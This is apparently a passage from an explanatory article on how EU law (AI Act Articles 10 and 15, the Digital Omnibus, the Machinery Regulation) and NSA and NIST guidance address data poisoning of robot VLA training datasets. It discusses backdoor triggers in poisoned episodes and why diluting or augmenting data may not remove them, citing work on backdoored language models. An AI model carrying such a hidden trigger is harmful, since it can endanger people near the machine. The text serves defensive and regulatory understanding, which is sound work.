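Two articles of the EU's AI Act are directly relevant to training data for high-risk systems. Article 10 covers data governance, including the detection and correction of biases likely to affect people's health and safety. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that providers should take measures to prevent. Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, so the article covers downloaded checkpoints as well as datasets.

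Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the products that must follow these articles. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains the two articles. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

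Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act will apply from the same date to high-risk AI in the other products that remain directly covered, and from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

The new machinery requirements may not cover every VLA model. They will apply to high-risk AI that is a safety component of a machine or is itself a product under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A policy for moving bricks has no safety function, but if it fails, the arm could hit someone, so a manufacturer would have to consider both parts of the definition.

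The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation includes a requirement headed "Protection against corruption". According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must also assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. An ordinary VLA policy may not fall into that category if its developers fix its weights before sale and it is used to move objects.

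Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on data governance and cybersecurity for AI, and that manufacturers now face a "two-year limbo". Moving machinery to a different part of the law did not by itself cause this wait, because the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk products until 2 August 2028. The move will delay protection for workers further only if the Commission misses its deadline, and will weaken it only if the new requirements are weaker than the AI Act's.

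### What official guidance advises

The NSA guidance is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends checking data before use, recording its origin and looking for anomalies before each training run. It also notes that there is no precise method for filtering malicious data out of very large datasets, and calls the task "a best-effort endeavor". If an organisation lacks the resources for the necessary checks, the guidance recommends avoiding data collected automatically from the web until there are better ways to establish trust. The same caution would be sensible for a small robotics team considering whether to train on 23,000 episodes from strangers.

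The guidance suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material. This gives a supplier a reason to check, but a supplier who had not noticed the 230 poisoned episodes could honestly sign the certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives teams a common vocabulary for describing poisoning and other threats. It doesn't specify how much poisoned data a robot dataset can safely contain.

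The NSA guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues' results with language models suggest this may not work against a backdoor, although extra clean data weakened one attack on a world model.

The guidance mentions adding data by making slightly altered copies of existing examples. If the team made ten copies of every episode left after screening, it would also make 230 copies of the 23 poisoned ones, and the poisoning rate would stay at 0.10%. Episodes that show correct behaviour with the trigger present would weaken the backdoor more, but the team can't collect them on purpose until it knows what the trigger is.
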